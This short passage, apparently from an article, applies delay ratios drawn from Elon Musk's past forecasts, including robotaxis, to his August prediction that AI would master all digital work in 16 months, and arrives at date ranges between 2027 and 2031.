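Musk's August forecast gave AI 16 months to master all digital work. Todd's rule would make that 16 to 48 months, putting the date between the end of 2027 and August 2030. Musk's own record suggests a longer delay. His 2024 forecast has already reached a delay ratio of 1.5, and the ratio for his robotaxis is 3.6. Applied to the August forecast, these ratios would put the date between August 2028 and the middle of 2031. These ranges assume that the event will happen at all, which a delay ratio can't show. A difference of three years is large for anyone planning around such a date. Musk himself wrote in November, in a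 post about superintelligence quoted by AzerNEWS, that "the precise timing of investment decisions is extremely important".
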